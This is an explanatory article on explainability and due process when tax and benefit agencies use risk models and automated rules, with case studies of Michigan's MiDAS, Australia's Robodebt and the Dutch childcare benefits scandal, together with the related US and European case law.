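# Explainability and due process in AI-driven tax enforcement and fraud detection

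## How a fraud flag becomes an audit or a penalty, and what due process requires

Tax authorities receive far more returns than their staff can read, so they use computers to select the ones most likely to contain errors or fraud. Benefit agencies do the same with claims. Explainability here is the degree to which someone can give an understandable account of how such a system got from its data to its output. Due process is the fair procedure a state owes people before it takes something from them, chiefly notice, reasons, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker. Both matter when a computer's selection leads to an audit or an accusation and the person wants to know why and to respond.

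Tax audits now commonly begin with a software flag. *AI Governance and Taxpayers' Rights in a Digital Age*, by Owens, Stern and colleagues, reports that about 95% of tax administrations run data-science tools on electronic records from third parties. It also describes an Austrian unit whose risk models went through 6.5 million cases and brought in about €185 million in 2023. In Britain, a system called Connect compares declared income with evidence of how people live, such as property listings and flight records. *Towards eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Tax Law*, by Kuźniacki, Almada and colleagues (2022), reports that Connect's output triggers more than 90% of enquiries in compliance risk cases. It also reports that Norway's VAT inspectors nearly doubled their share of successful audits once software helped choose the cases.

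### From a return to a penalty

A hypothetical grocery shop files a value-added tax (VAT) return showing €147,000 in sales for the year, €140,000 by card and €7,000 in cash.

The tax authority's computers first check the return against records from other sources, such as card companies, in a process called data matching. Here, the card companies' figures agree with the return. The owner has lost a little privacy, probably without knowing it, and nobody has had to prove anything.

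Next, a model gives the return a risk score, which ranks how likely it is to contain an error or fraud. Similar shops nearby take about 30% of their sales in cash, but this one reports under 5% and filed a return late last year, so it scores high. An officer or an automatic cut-off in the software then queues the return for closer review. This step, called selection, doesn't change the tax bill and usually requires no proof of wrongdoing, though some authorities withhold a refund during the review.

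The audit begins when the tax authority writes to the business owner asking for invoices, till records and bank statements. The owner then loses working days and pays an accountant. If the auditor finds nothing wrong with the records, the matter ends.

*Case of Jussila v. Finland* (2006), from the European Court of Human Rights, illustrates the later steps. An audit that starts with a risk score follows the same steps, although this case involved no dispute about software. In May 1998 a Finnish tax office asked Esa Jussila, who ran a car-repair workshop, to comment on alleged errors in his VAT declarations for 1994 and 1995. Within seven weeks it found his receipts and invoices inadequate and issued an assessment, the formal decision on how much he owed. It based the assessment on an estimate of his income that was higher than what he had declared.

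The grocer's sales can be estimated the same way. If cash should make up 30% of sales, then €140,000 of card sales implies a total of €140,000 ÷ 0.7 = €200,000. That is €53,000 more than the shop declared, which adds €10,600 in tax at a VAT rate of 20%. Nobody has found the missing €53,000 in sales, but the estimate is used because the owner's books were too poor to rule those sales out.

Jussila's tax office added a surcharge of 10%, or €308.80, on top of the tax. This was a penalty, which usually requires some kind of fault. Finnish law allowed a surcharge of up to 20% if someone had filed late or given essentially incomplete information without a justifiable reason, and up to twice the tax if they still failed to comply after an express request.

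Jussila appealed and asked for an oral hearing so that he could cross-examine the tax inspector. The administrative court took written statements from the inspector and from Jussila's expert, and let Jussila comment on the inspector's. It found a hearing manifestly unnecessary and rejected his claims in June 2000. The Supreme Administrative Court refused leave to appeal in March 2001, almost three years after the first letter. Oral hearings were rare, and in 2005 the same administrative court held them in three of the 505 VAT cases it handled. Still, the appeal was the first stage at which someone outside the tax office looked at the case, and both courts had full power over facts and law and could have quashed the tax office's decision.

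### Rules, statistical models and learned models

What the authority can tell the grocer depends partly on what kind of system did the flagging.

A fixed rule is a rule that a person wrote down, such as "flag any return whose declared sales are lower than its card receipts". An officer can quote the rule, and the business owner can check it against the return. A bad rule is bad for everyone it flags, and anyone who reads it can see why.

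With a statistical model, a person chooses a few inputs and a formula, and the weights come from past audits. In a common type, logistic regression, the model adds up weighted facts into a total *z* and turns it into a probability, *p* = 1/(1 + e^−z). Suppose the total starts at −3, a cash share under 10% adds 1.5, and a late return adds 1. The grocer's total is then −0.5, which gives a probability of 0.38. If the weights are sound, about 38 in 100 audited shops with that profile had under-declared. A score like this can be excellent for ranking a million returns, but a fraud flag based on it would more likely be wrong than right about the grocer.

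Learned models, such as neural networks, take in many more inputs and find combinations among them during training. The border with statistical models is fuzzy, since regression weights also come from data, but a person can follow a sum of three terms and not one with thousands of interacting terms. Kuźniacki and colleagues say authorities tend to choose opaque models because readable ones perform worse on very large datasets and can become too complicated even for experts to follow. They imagine an officer who receives a score of 0.853. The officer has to interpret it as a sign of serious fraud risk and also work out whether it rests on something unlawful, such as a link between a foreign birthplace and high risk, which the score alone does not show.

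### What due process requires

The US Supreme Court's most concrete account of a full hearing concerns welfare payments. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), it held that before ending these payments, an agency must give timely notice with detailed reasons, let the recipient confront adverse witnesses and present arguments and evidence orally, allow the recipient to hire a lawyer, and provide an impartial decision-maker. The decision-maker must rely only on the legal rules and the evidence from the hearing, so an undisclosed risk score could play no part in the decision. The decision-maker must also state the reasons for the decision and the evidence relied on.

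In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), reprinted in Open Casebook's *12 Constitutional Requirements*, the Supreme Court held that when a legislature leaves it to a subordinate body to determine a tax, the taxpayer must have notice and a hearing. Letting the taxpayer file objections was not enough, because the taxpayer also needed the chance to support them with argument and proof.

Any tax office investigates people and then rules on what it has found, which makes it hard to be impartial. US law allows this if a neutral adjudicator can later rehear all the facts and law from scratch, a rule that EBSCO's *Procedural due process* traces to *Marshall v. Jerrico* (1980). An appeal body that simply accepted the fraud score would not meet this requirement.

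The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. In the United States, the taxpayer usually has to show that an ordinary assessment is wrong, while the tax authority has to prove fraud by clear and convincing evidence before it can add the civil fraud penalty. But the burden can shift without a formal ruling, as in the grocer's case. Once the €53,000 estimate is on paper, the owner has to prove that cash sales never happened, and few people keep records that could show this. Jussila similarly argued that, without an oral hearing, the burden of proof in practice fell on him.

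The standard American answer to how much process someone is owed, and when, comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, which the Social Security Administration reprinted as its own ruling, *SSR 76-23c* (1976). Eldridge received disability benefits for chronic anxiety and back strain. In 1972 he filled in a questionnaire, and a state agency gathered reports from his physician and a psychiatric consultant. The agency then wrote to him that it had tentatively found that his disability had ended, and explained why. He replied that it already had enough evidence to show he was disabled, and his benefits stopped. He could have had a hearing after that, but he sued, arguing that the hearing should come before benefits are stopped.

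The Court weighed three factors:

1. the private interest that the official action affects;
2. the risk that the existing procedure takes that interest away wrongly, and the probable value of additional or different safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the money and administrative effort that the extra safeguards would cost.

The Court treated the cost of a safeguard as relevant but not controlling, and it gave substantial weight to the good-faith judgment of the officials who had designed the procedure. It stopped short of an arithmetic test, under which a safeguard would be due when Δp × L > C, where Δp is the drop in the chance of a wrong decision, L is the person's loss from one, and C is the cost of the safeguard.

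Eldridge lost by six votes to two. The Court expected less hardship than in *Goldberg* because disability benefits do not depend on financial need, though it admitted that more than a year could pass between the cut-off and a decision after a hearing. It considered medical reports a more reliable basis for decisions than the credibility judgments made in welfare cases. It also relied on recipients' access to the agency's reasons, a summary of the evidence, and everything the agency had used, all before payments stopped. For tax AI, this access matters more than the outcome, because the judgment gives much less support to a tax authority that does not provide it.

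Another part of the reasoning helps the authorities, because the Court measured the risk of error across "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". A model that does well overall but badly on one small group of taxpayers could look acceptable on that measure.

Under these factors, the authority owes the grocer very little process when it selects the return for audit. The owner stands to lose time and fees but no property, so a court might well find no deprivation and never weigh the factors. The chance of picking an honest shop is high, at 62%, but the audit is meant to find out which shops are honest, and a hearing beforehand would add little. Hearings for every selected return would be expensive, and publishing the selection criteria might help people evade them. Holding a refund changes the balance because it leaves the owner without money they may be counting on, possibly for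 months.

For a penalty, by contrast, the factors strongly favor notice, reasons, access to the evidence and a hearing. The owner faces a financial loss and an official finding of fault. The issue is often what someone knew or intended, which a score does not help prove. That question depends on credibility, and the Court in *Goldberg* found written submissions a poor way to settle such questions. Far fewer people receive penalties than scores, so hearings cost less in total.

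### Reasons, defence and Article 6 in Europe

European law provides similar protections through several sources that differ in scope. Most countries have some form of the duty to give reasons. *Exploring explainable AI in the tax domain* (Górski, Kuźniacki and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a duty to state clearly and precisely the facts and law behind a decision, with reasons that reflect the authority's real motives. The duty still applies when software plays a role in the decision, although secrecy rules may let the authority withhold some facts. The authority must also explain more when it has more discretion. Kuźniacki and colleagues give the example of a tax exemption for anyone who has held 10% of a company for two years, where the tax office need only confirm that the conditions are met, whereas under a general anti-abuse clause it must set out its choices and legal reasoning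 in detail.

The rights of defence apply earlier, before the decision. In *Sopropé* (2008) the EU's Court of Justice held that people whose interests a decision significantly affects must be able to comment effectively on the information the authority intends to rely on. For the grocer, that means seeing the 30% benchmark while there is still time to dispute it. These rights depend on a link to EU law, which VAT has but a purely domestic tax may not. Separately, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions with legal or similar effects that a machine makes without meaningful human involvement.

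Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair hearing before an independent tribunal. Under *Ferrazzini v. Italy* (2001), it does not apply to disputes over the tax itself. It does apply to a "criminal charge", which the European Court of Human Rights identifies by considering how national law classifies the offence, the nature of the offence, and how severe a penalty the person risks. The nature of the offence can be enough even if the penalty is not severe. In *Jussila*, the court held by thirteen votes to four that Article 6 covered a €308.80 surcharge, because the surcharge applied to taxpayers generally and was meant to punish and deter.

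The Court then ruled, by fourteen to three, that the taxpayer had not needed an oral hearing. It reasoned that tax surcharges fall outside the "hard core of criminal law", so Article 6 guarantees need not apply "with their full stringency", and that he had had ample opportunity to argue in writing. Judge Loucaides, in dissent, saw no way to draw this distinction and thought that everyone facing a criminal charge should be able to examine witnesses. Four other judges thought that Article 6 should not apply to a small administrative surcharge at all.

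In the grocer's case, the €10,600 in tax falls outside Article 6, but a 10% surcharge of €1,060 falls within it. The tax lawyer Philip Baker has pointed out this oddity, and Kuźniacki and colleagues call it "bizarre". The gap in protection is a little narrower in practice, because judges can seldom examine a surcharge without looking at the tax assessment it is based on. The EU's newer AI Act does not close the rest of the gap. It puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, and Owens and colleagues point out that this class excludes the systems tax authorities use in administrative proceedings.

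### Does the selection itself need an explanation?

Nobody seriously disputes that an assessment needs reasons. The harder claim is that the detection system must be explainable too. Kuźniacki (2022), in *How constitutional principles pave the way to eXplainable AI in tax law*, argues for it from constitutional principle, and the longer article with colleagues extends the argument to the choice of whom to inspect. Laid out step by step, it runs like this:

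1. Only a statute can impose a tax, and the authority may act only as the law permits.
2. The authority must therefore be able to justify each decision that affects a taxpayer, with its real motives.
3. When a system's output shaped the decision, that output is among the real motives.
4. If nobody can explain the output, neither the taxpayer nor a court can tell whether it was lawful, arbitrary or discriminatory.
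5. Choosing whom to inspect is a decision of this kind.
6. So the systems that choose must be explainable.

The early steps are sound for assessments, although Kuźniacki overstates the first by claiming that constitutional principles leave officials no discretion over tax provisions. The anti-abuse clauses show that they have some. The fourth step is supported by the fact that software has bugs, which someone must be able to find. One estimate he cites is between 1 and 25 bugs per thousand lines of code.

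The disagreement is over step five. The objection is that an audit is only an inquiry. If the auditor finds a second till with €53,000 of unrecorded sales, the assessment rests on that evidence, whether the audit was prompted by a neural network, a neighbour's tip or a lottery. If the auditor finds nothing, there is no assessment to explain. Lawyers have long drawn this distinction for judges, between what first inclines a judge towards one side and whether good reasons support the ruling. Inspectors also chose their targets on hunches for generations without being asked to publish them.

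Authorities also argue that if people knew the criteria, they could arrange their returns to stay under the threshold. This is a fair worry, but secrecy does not hide the criteria equally well from everyone. A corner shop cannot work them out, whereas Kuźniacki and colleagues observe that large consultancies can do so by comparing the audits of many clients, and can then sell the result.

A fraud flag can do more than raise a question about a taxpayer. An audit costs the taxpayer money even when it finds nothing wrong, and a held refund costs more. In Poland, a system called STIR gives each business a risk indicator, which the revenue authority can use to block the business's bank account or cancel its VAT registration. Kuźniacki and colleagues report that the authority does not disclose the algorithms to the business or the courts, even during litigation.

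Discrimination is a harder problem for the objectors. Suppose the model sends auditors mostly to shops whose owners were born abroad. Every resulting assessment may be correct because the auditors found a second till each time, yet honest immigrant owners would still face far more audits than other honest owners. Appeals would not reveal this, because owners who hid sales would lose on the evidence and honest owners would have no assessment to appeal. Only someone who can examine the model's selections as a whole would see the disparity.

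That reply supports only a narrower conclusion: a court or an outside auditor must be able to examine how the system selects cases, and the person affected needs reasons whenever a flag by itself freezes money. It does not show that the grocer should receive the model's criteria before the audit starts. Kuźniacki and colleagues themselves move partway towards this view when they propose that judges could see the training data and the weight of each input, while the taxpayer gets a plainer account of why the system produced this outcome and not another.

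### A true explanation of a wrong accusation

Much of the argument over these systems goes wrong because people use one word for four different things. The grocer can separate them.

The three-term model above is interpretable because an official can read all of it and see how it works. Górski and colleagues distinguish this property of the model from explainability, which is the possibility of building an interface that lets a person make sense of a model, even one that nobody can read directly. An explanation is what the owner might receive, which here would be that the low cash share raised the estimated risk from 12% to 38%, on top of the late return.

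That explanation is true. It would still be true if the shop had hidden nothing and the owner had stopped taking cash in February after a burglary, because the cash share was low and did raise the score.

A justification would have to cite records of sales that the shop made and did not declare, and the provision of the VAT law that taxes them. Górski and colleagues argue that explanation methods cannot by definition produce this, because they describe how a system behaves, whereas a justification concerns the legal validity of a decision. If an opaque model flags a real fraud and the auditor then proves it from the till records, the decision is justified even though the model's output remains unexplained. But an authority cannot offer the score as its reason. Kuźniacki and colleagues see little difference between telling a taxpayer that a decision follows from an AI system's output and giving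 no reasons at all.

Contestability is the practical ability to challenge a decision before someone who is able and willing to change it. The grocer has a police report, a dated photograph of the "cards only" sign and bank records showing that cash deposits stopped in February. This evidence is enough if the grocer learns in time that the cash share is the issue, can afford to respond, and reaches an official who is allowed to set the estimate aside. If the official has no power to depart from the estimate, or the bill falls due before anyone reads the evidence, the grocer may still have to pay the €10,600 despite fully understanding the score.

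## Michigan's MiDAS and Australia's Robodebt, where automatic rules made the accusation

An auditor reviews the grocer's risk score before the tax agency issues a bill. Benefit agencies in Michigan and Australia removed that kind of human review. Their software compared what people had reported with wage or tax records, and a mismatch could lead directly to a demand for money. Both systems relied on fixed rules rather than advanced AI, and the central calculation in each was simple division.

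### How Michigan turned quarterly wages into weekly lies

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency switched on the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The federal trial court that heard the main lawsuit, in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* (2020), called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It ran on logic trees, branching rules that agency staff wrote and a contractor coded.

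A fraud case usually began when a former employer objected to the claim, for example by writing that the worker had quit, or when the software found that someone had earned wages in the same quarter they drew benefits. The wage match was flawed because employers reported wages by the quarter, while people claimed benefits by the week. The agency therefore divided the quarter's wages by 13 and treated the result as the person's earnings in each week, a practice known as income spreading.

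Judge Alice Batchelder gives an example in her dissent from *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a ruling of the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan. A woman draws benefits in January, finds a job, and earns $1,300 in March. Spreading those earnings evenly over the quarter's 13 weeks gives her $100 a week, which makes her truthful January claims look false.

The same arithmetic appears in the case of Khadija Cole, one of the people who sued. A February 2015 notice listed her wages as exactly $733.45 in every week from early April to late June 2014. The agency concluded that it had overpaid her by $362 in each of those 13 weeks, or $4,706 in total, and added a penalty of four times that amount, $18,824.

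A consulting firm, CSG Government Solutions, had suggested the averaging, but only for cases where the employer did not respond and the claimant gave no credible figures. CSG also wanted an examiner to review each decision the system proposed and the agency's questionnaire to state clearly that the inquiry concerned fraud. The agency adopted neither safeguard. But CSG had also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought such findings were too hard on people.

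### How silence became fraud

After flagging a person, MiDAS sent them a questionnaire. Its title mentioned "possible ineligibility or disqualification", and the word "fraud" did not appear. The first question was whether the person had intentionally given false information to obtain benefits. The second was why they had believed they were entitled to the money, with eight answers to choose from. Batchelder describes how the software handled each answer.

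| Response | Result |
|---|---|
| "I needed the money"; someone else filed the claim; someone else reported for me; no reply in time | Fraud |
| Had not yet been paid; reported net pay instead of gross; did not understand how to report; thought the employer reported it | Overpayment by mistake |
| "Other" | Left the automatic process |

Answering "No" to the first question made no difference. None of the eight answers let people say they had met the conditions for benefits, and one of them, "I needed the money", is true of nearly everyone who has lost a job. The form invited people to attach a statement and evidence, but the software ignored these unless the person had also chosen "Other".

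People had 10 days to reply if they chose online correspondence and 14 if they used paper. The form did not warn them that the agency would treat a failure to reply as fraud, although the agency's older questionnaire had. Many people never saw the form. MiDAS searched up to six years of past claims, so it often contacted people who had long since stopped drawing benefits, through online accounts they no longer opened or at addresses they had left. The US Department of Labor later found that most of the automatic fraud findings came from people not replying.

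Failure to answer an agency's letter can be evidence of dishonesty if honest people are more likely than dishonest ones to reply, but it is almost no evidence when neither group has read the letter.

Kristen Mendyk's file shows how little anyone looked at the cases. The system moved them from "pending adjudication" to "issue closed" within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m., and the agency sent the results to an address she had left. She later admitted reporting the wrong wages but said it was a mistake. Fraud requires intent, and the trial court found that MiDAS had no programming to determine whether someone had intended to mislead.

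After a fraud finding, the agency sent three notices. One gave a reason for the overpayment, such as that the person had quit a job voluntarily. Another, with the same title and form number, accused the person of intentionally misleading the agency but did not explain why the agency thought the error was intentional. The last demanded repayment and a penalty, usually four times the overpayment for larger sums. Interest ran at 1% a month. Batchelder calculates that a person overpaid $400 would owe $3,232 after four years, including a $1,600 penalty and $1,232 in interest.

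The person then had 30 days to appeal. The notices gave a phone number for questions, but a state audit found that the agency left more than 90% of calls unanswered. If the person did not appeal, MiDAS sent them a demand for payment, then sent the federal and state tax authorities a request for the person's tax refunds. If the refunds did not cover the debt, the agency took part of the person's wages. Michelle Davison, another plaintiff, testified that she first heard of the accusation when the federal tax authority told her that her refund was gone.

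Replying on time did not always stop the agency from collecting. Grant Bauserman, whose case reached the state's highest court, was entitled to his benefits but received a demand for $19,910 in December 2014. He protested through the agency's website before the deadline. *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) recounts that the hearing office sent his case back to the agency, which took his tax refund in June 2015 without having resolved the protest. In September the agency read what he had submitted and declared its own findings "null and void". It later returned the money.

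### What the state found when it checked

The agency stopped deciding fraud cases automatically in August 2015. The following month, a Labor Department official warned the agency's director that an automated system could not make fraud findings, which required a full investigation and a chance to rebut the allegations. According to a 2021 opinion in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, the director replied that staff had searched the federal manuals and found no such limit. In November, the Labor Department formally found that the practice broke federal law.

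The best-known figure for MiDAS is an error rate of 93%, which comes from a state review of 22,427 automatically decided cases (Associated Press, 2017). Courts have sometimes credited the figure to the state's Auditor General, and Batchelder notes that others have since questioned it.

The final review, published in August 2017, is a better basis because it covered more cases and counted separately the ones staff had worked on. In *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, which oversaw the unemployment agency, reported on 62,784 fraud penalties that people had not appealed. The computer alone had decided 40,195 of them, and the state reversed 85% of those. Investigators had handled the other 22,589 after a computer flag, and the state reversed 44%. In total, roughly 44,000 fraud findings were wrong. The agency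 said it was refunding more than $20.8 million.

In most of the reversed cases, the agency still thought it had overpaid the person but found no intent to defraud. So the 85% measures how often the fraud label was wrong, and a smaller share of people owed nothing. The label mattered even for people who had been overpaid, because it brought the penalty. Someone overpaid $1,000 by mistake owed $1,000, and the fraud finding raised that to $5,000 before interest.

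The 44% figure is also a reason for caution about human review. Staff could decide cases using the same logic trees as the software, which required a fraud finding when someone did not reply, and people who have to apply a faulty rule will often repeat its errors.

### What the courts decided

*Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* began as a proposed class action in 2017. In a decision on 3 January 2019, the Sixth Circuit considered whether officials who had run MiDAS could be sued for denying people due process. The officials claimed qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a right that was clearly established at the time.

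The court applied the three factors from *Mathews v. Eldridge*. The plaintiffs had a large private interest, since unemployment benefits, wages and tax refunds are all property under the Constitution. The risk of error was "profound", given the alleged rate of 93%. The state had a legitimate interest in saving money and staff time, but that interest was not strong enough to excuse it from giving adequate notice before taking property.

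The officials replied that people could appeal, but the court rejected this argument for two reasons. A remedy after the fact can sometimes be enough when an official does something random and unauthorized, but here the agency had followed its own established procedure. The right to appeal within 30 days was also of little use because, according to the complaint, most people learned of the finding after the deadline.

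The officials also argued that no earlier case had required them to stop using a faulty computer system, and that the system had made the findings, not them. The judges thought the first argument would let officials escape liability for any violation by adopting a new technology to commit it. They answered the second argument by saying that "MiDAS did not create itself," since people had designed it, set its rules and enforced its results.

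But that ruling assumed the allegations were true, as a court must at that stage. By the appeal four years later, the trial court had refused to let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of a class, and only four of them remained. Evidence showed that none had lost ongoing payments because of MiDAS. They had received fraud findings about past benefits and could appeal at several levels before the agency took their money or refused new claims months or years later.

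On 15 June 2023 the Sixth Circuit voted two to one to grant the two remaining supervisors immunity. The majority held that no earlier case had clearly established that the forms violated due process, and it did not decide whether they did. It relied on the trial court's view that one of the notices adequately described why the agency thought it had overpaid. The majority also criticized the system, writing that letting a program make findings about intent does "not make sense" and that income spreading does not either. But it added that it would have ruled the same way if staff had done every step by hand.

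Batchelder would have let a jury hear the case. In her view, the loss occurred when the agency found people guilty and imposed the penalty, so notice and a hearing had to come before that. The dispute matters for any automated accusation, because if a fraud finding counts as an internal step until the agency takes money, the agency can accuse first and rely on the appeal period to make the process fair. The majority's approach works tolerably well for someone who receives the letter and understands it, but many people in Michigan had not.

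People had more recourse under state law. Bauserman had sued the agency itself in 2015 under Michigan's constitution. On 26 July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held, by four votes to three, that people can claim money damages from the state when it violates their constitutional rights, unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or another branch already provides an adequate remedy. Neither exception applied. The ordinary appeals could correct a decision about benefits, but the plaintiffs were complaining that the state had seized their property without a fair procedure. Two of the three dissenters thought that only the legislature could create such a claim. The third, Justice Clement, objected to replacing the test that lower courts had been using, under which she would have denied damages.

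Three months later, the state agreed to pay $20 million (Michigan Attorney General, *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action*, 2022), and a judge gave final approval on 29 January 2024. About 3,200 people shared the money (Bridge Michigan, 2024), an average of $6,250 each before legal fees. Around 40,000 people had been falsely accused, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023). Most could not share in the settlement, partly because an earlier ruling had limited the case to people from whom the state first collected on or after 9 March 2015. Michigan also passed a law that forbids fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer.

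### Robodebt

Australia's welfare agency, Centrelink, made the same mistake with a longer period. Its debt scheme, known as Robodebt, ran from 2015 and used income data from the Australian Taxation Office. The data showed a person's earnings for a year, or for the period an employer had entered on a form, but benefits depended on income in each fortnight. When Centrelink had no fortnightly records, it divided the total evenly across the period, which for a full year meant dividing by 26.

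Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights from July to December, A$26,000 in total, and claims no benefits. The job ends in January, and the person claims unemployment benefits until June, truthfully reporting zero income in each of the remaining 13 fortnights. The Australian tax year begins in July, so both periods fall in the same tax year.

The averaging formula gives an income of A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 for every fortnight of the year. The person reported zero income for the 13 fortnights on benefits, so they appear to have hidden A$13,000. Under a simplified benefit rule that takes away 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above A$100, the agency would calculate an overpayment of 0.5 × A$900 = A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in total, even though the person was not overpaid at all.

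The tax office's figure and the division are both correct, but many patterns of pay add up to A$26,000, and the total doesn't show which one a person had. Averaging gives the right answer for people with steady pay all year, who are least likely to need unemployment benefits. It is most misleading for casual workers, students with holiday jobs and anyone who moved between work and benefits.

Before Robodebt, Centrelink used tax data mainly to decide whose records to examine, and staff could then ask employers for payroll details. Under Robodebt, the agency wrote to people and asked them to confirm or correct the tax office's figure online. If they did not respond, or if they confirmed the annual figure, it could calculate a debt from the average. A person who truthfully confirmed earning A$26,000 in the year could therefore end up with a debt. To avoid this, people had to produce payslips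 or bank statements, sometimes from several years earlier.

Deanna Amato, a Melbourne council worker, received a demand for A$2,754 over student benefits she had drawn in 2012. The agency took her tax refund of about A$1,700 as part payment. She sued in the Federal Court with the help of Victoria Legal Aid, and the government dropped the debt before the case was heard.

On 27 November 2019, in *Amato v Commonwealth*, Justice Davies made orders that both sides had agreed to. The orders declared that the demand was not valid, because the information before the decision-maker could not satisfy anyone that Amato owed the debt. Nothing in it showed that she had earned the averaged amount in any particular fortnight. The agency therefore also had no basis for adding a 10% penalty or seizing her refund. Because the government consented, the case produced no long judgment on the law. It was still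 enough to end the scheme's main method, and the government had already announced that month that it would stop raising debts from averages alone.

A class action followed. According to Justice Murphy's June 2021 judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth (No 2)*, the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. It agreed to refund the money, drop the remaining debts and pay A$112 million more, including legal costs. Murphy thought it should have been obvious to senior officials and ministers that many people on benefits do not have a stable income.

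The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the social services department had advised that income averaging did not fit the legislation, but the proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention the problem. Holmes found that Scott Morrison, then the minister responsible and later prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled, a finding he rejected.

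The report also found that individual appeals succeeded but did not change the scheme. From 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal set aside debts because averaged income did not prove them. The department did not appeal these decisions to a court, where a loss would have been public and binding, and Centrelink kept sending the same demands to other people.

In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million to settle a new claim. The claimants had gone back to court after the Royal Commission uncovered evidence of what officials had known. The agreement, which needed the Federal Court's approval, would bring total compensation to A$587 million, not counting the refunds.

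### An explanation is no substitute for evidence

People accused by MiDAS could rarely find out what allegations they had to answer. The questionnaire gave no grounds, and the notices never explained why the agency thought an error was intentional. Michigan did give some explanation, since the Sixth Circuit's majority was right that one notice described the overpayment. But nobody could use that description to contest the fraud charge, which accounted for most of the money at stake. A better explanation would have helped some of these people. For example, someone who knew that the agency had counted part of her March wages as January income could have sent in a payslip.

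Robodebt is a harder case than MiDAS for anyone who hopes that explainability will protect people. Its formula fits in one sentence, and newspapers had explained it by early 2017, yet the demands continued for almost three more years. The Royal Commission recommended that agencies explain automated decisions in plain language and open their rules to independent experts. Both measures would make such a scheme easier to challenge. But a complete explanation of how a Robodebt debt arose would have told people only that Centrelink had divided their annual income by 26, which does not show that they owed the money.

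The agency's failure was to shift the burden of proof onto the person it accused. The law required a basis for concluding that the person had earned too much in particular fortnights. The agency had none, and instead of looking for one, it required the person to show that the average was wrong.

An agency can reasonably ask the person first, since people have better access to their own payslips than the government does, and tax law often expects taxpayers to keep records and lose if they cannot produce them. That does not justify treating the lack of an answer as proof. Employers hold the same payroll records, usually in better order, and an agency has more power to obtain them than someone who left the job five years ago. The grocer's tax office at least had poor books to justify its estimate. Cole and Amato had broken no duty that would make an invented weekly or fortnightly income a fair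 substitute for the real one.

Michigan's review shows how much the burden of proof can affect outcomes. In *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the agency reported that it had re-examined 14,454 of the cases in which staff had been involved and reversed 6,872. In 72% of those reversals, or almost 5,000 cases, the original finding relied on averaged wages. The Labor Department had by then disallowed averaging, so the agency reversed such a finding unless the employer supplied weekly wages, and employers often did not. The claimants in those cases did not have to produce anything new, because the agency had to prove its accusation and could not do so without the weekly figures.

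## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal and the tax authority's fraud blacklist

In the Netherlands, software selected people to check and officials decided what happened next, whereas in Michigan and Australia software generated the accusations. The Dutch tax authority, the Belastingdienst, also pays childcare benefit, which refunds part of what parents spend on registered childcare. During the 2010s it wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded sums that many could not pay. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The authority also kept a register of people it suspected of fraud, most of whom knew nothing about it.

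### How the model chose applications

The tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance, using the parent's own figures, and settles the final amount after the year ends. Each month it decided most applications automatically. From 2013 until July 2020, a risk classification model selected some for an official to check before a decision was made. The head of the benefits division said the aim was to catch mistakes early and spare parents large repayments later.

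*De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020), a report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), describes how the model worked. The tax authority trained it on past applications that officials had found correct or incorrect. The model compared each new application with these on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare centre. The more an application resembled the incorrect ones, the closer its risk score came to 1. Staff said officials received the 100 highest-scoring applications each month, but the benefits division said officials in principle checked every application scoring above 0.8 and then the highest-scoring ones below that.

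Training produced a scorecard that gave points for each indicator. One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch, and the model counted people with a second nationality as Dutch. On the May 2018 scorecard, one answer was worth 8 points and the other −1. The head of the division said that not being Dutch raised the risk but could not produce a high score alone. The tax authority dropped the indicator in October 2018 because it no longer helped predict errors.

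Nationality is somewhat relevant to childcare benefit, because a foreigner must be living in the country lawfully to receive it. But the model had no indicator for lawful residence. A German registered with a Dutch municipality, who met the condition, got the same nationality points as someone without a residence permit. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that the nationality indicator was unnecessary and discriminatory. It later fined the finance minister €2.75 million over the use of nationality data, the trade magazine Computable reported.

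Removing that one indicator would probably have left most of the people selected in the top risk group, because they scored high on many indicators at once. Officials therefore often could not have given a parent a single fact that explained her selection. A government analysis from 2022 found that officials had checked about 79,000 people after the model selected them between 2014 and 2019. Single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were overrepresented.

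The same analysis found a discriminatory effect in an indicator that combined a person's age with their citizen service number. People born in the Netherlands get this number at birth and immigrants get it after they arrive, so the combination can reveal origin even in a model that doesn't use nationality.

### What the officials knew

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) calls the model a black box because the official who received a selected application could not see which indicators had raised its score. But the model could be partly explained. Investigators from the data protection authority obtained eight scorecards, each listing the points for every indicator. The scorecards did not explain everything, since the weights changed as the model learned and indicators could strengthen or weaken one another. Still, the tax authority could have shown the official which indicators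 had added the most points.

In 2021 the government told parliament that it could not hand over the model because software could not easily be converted into readable documents. It later published the model, after parliament asked for it.

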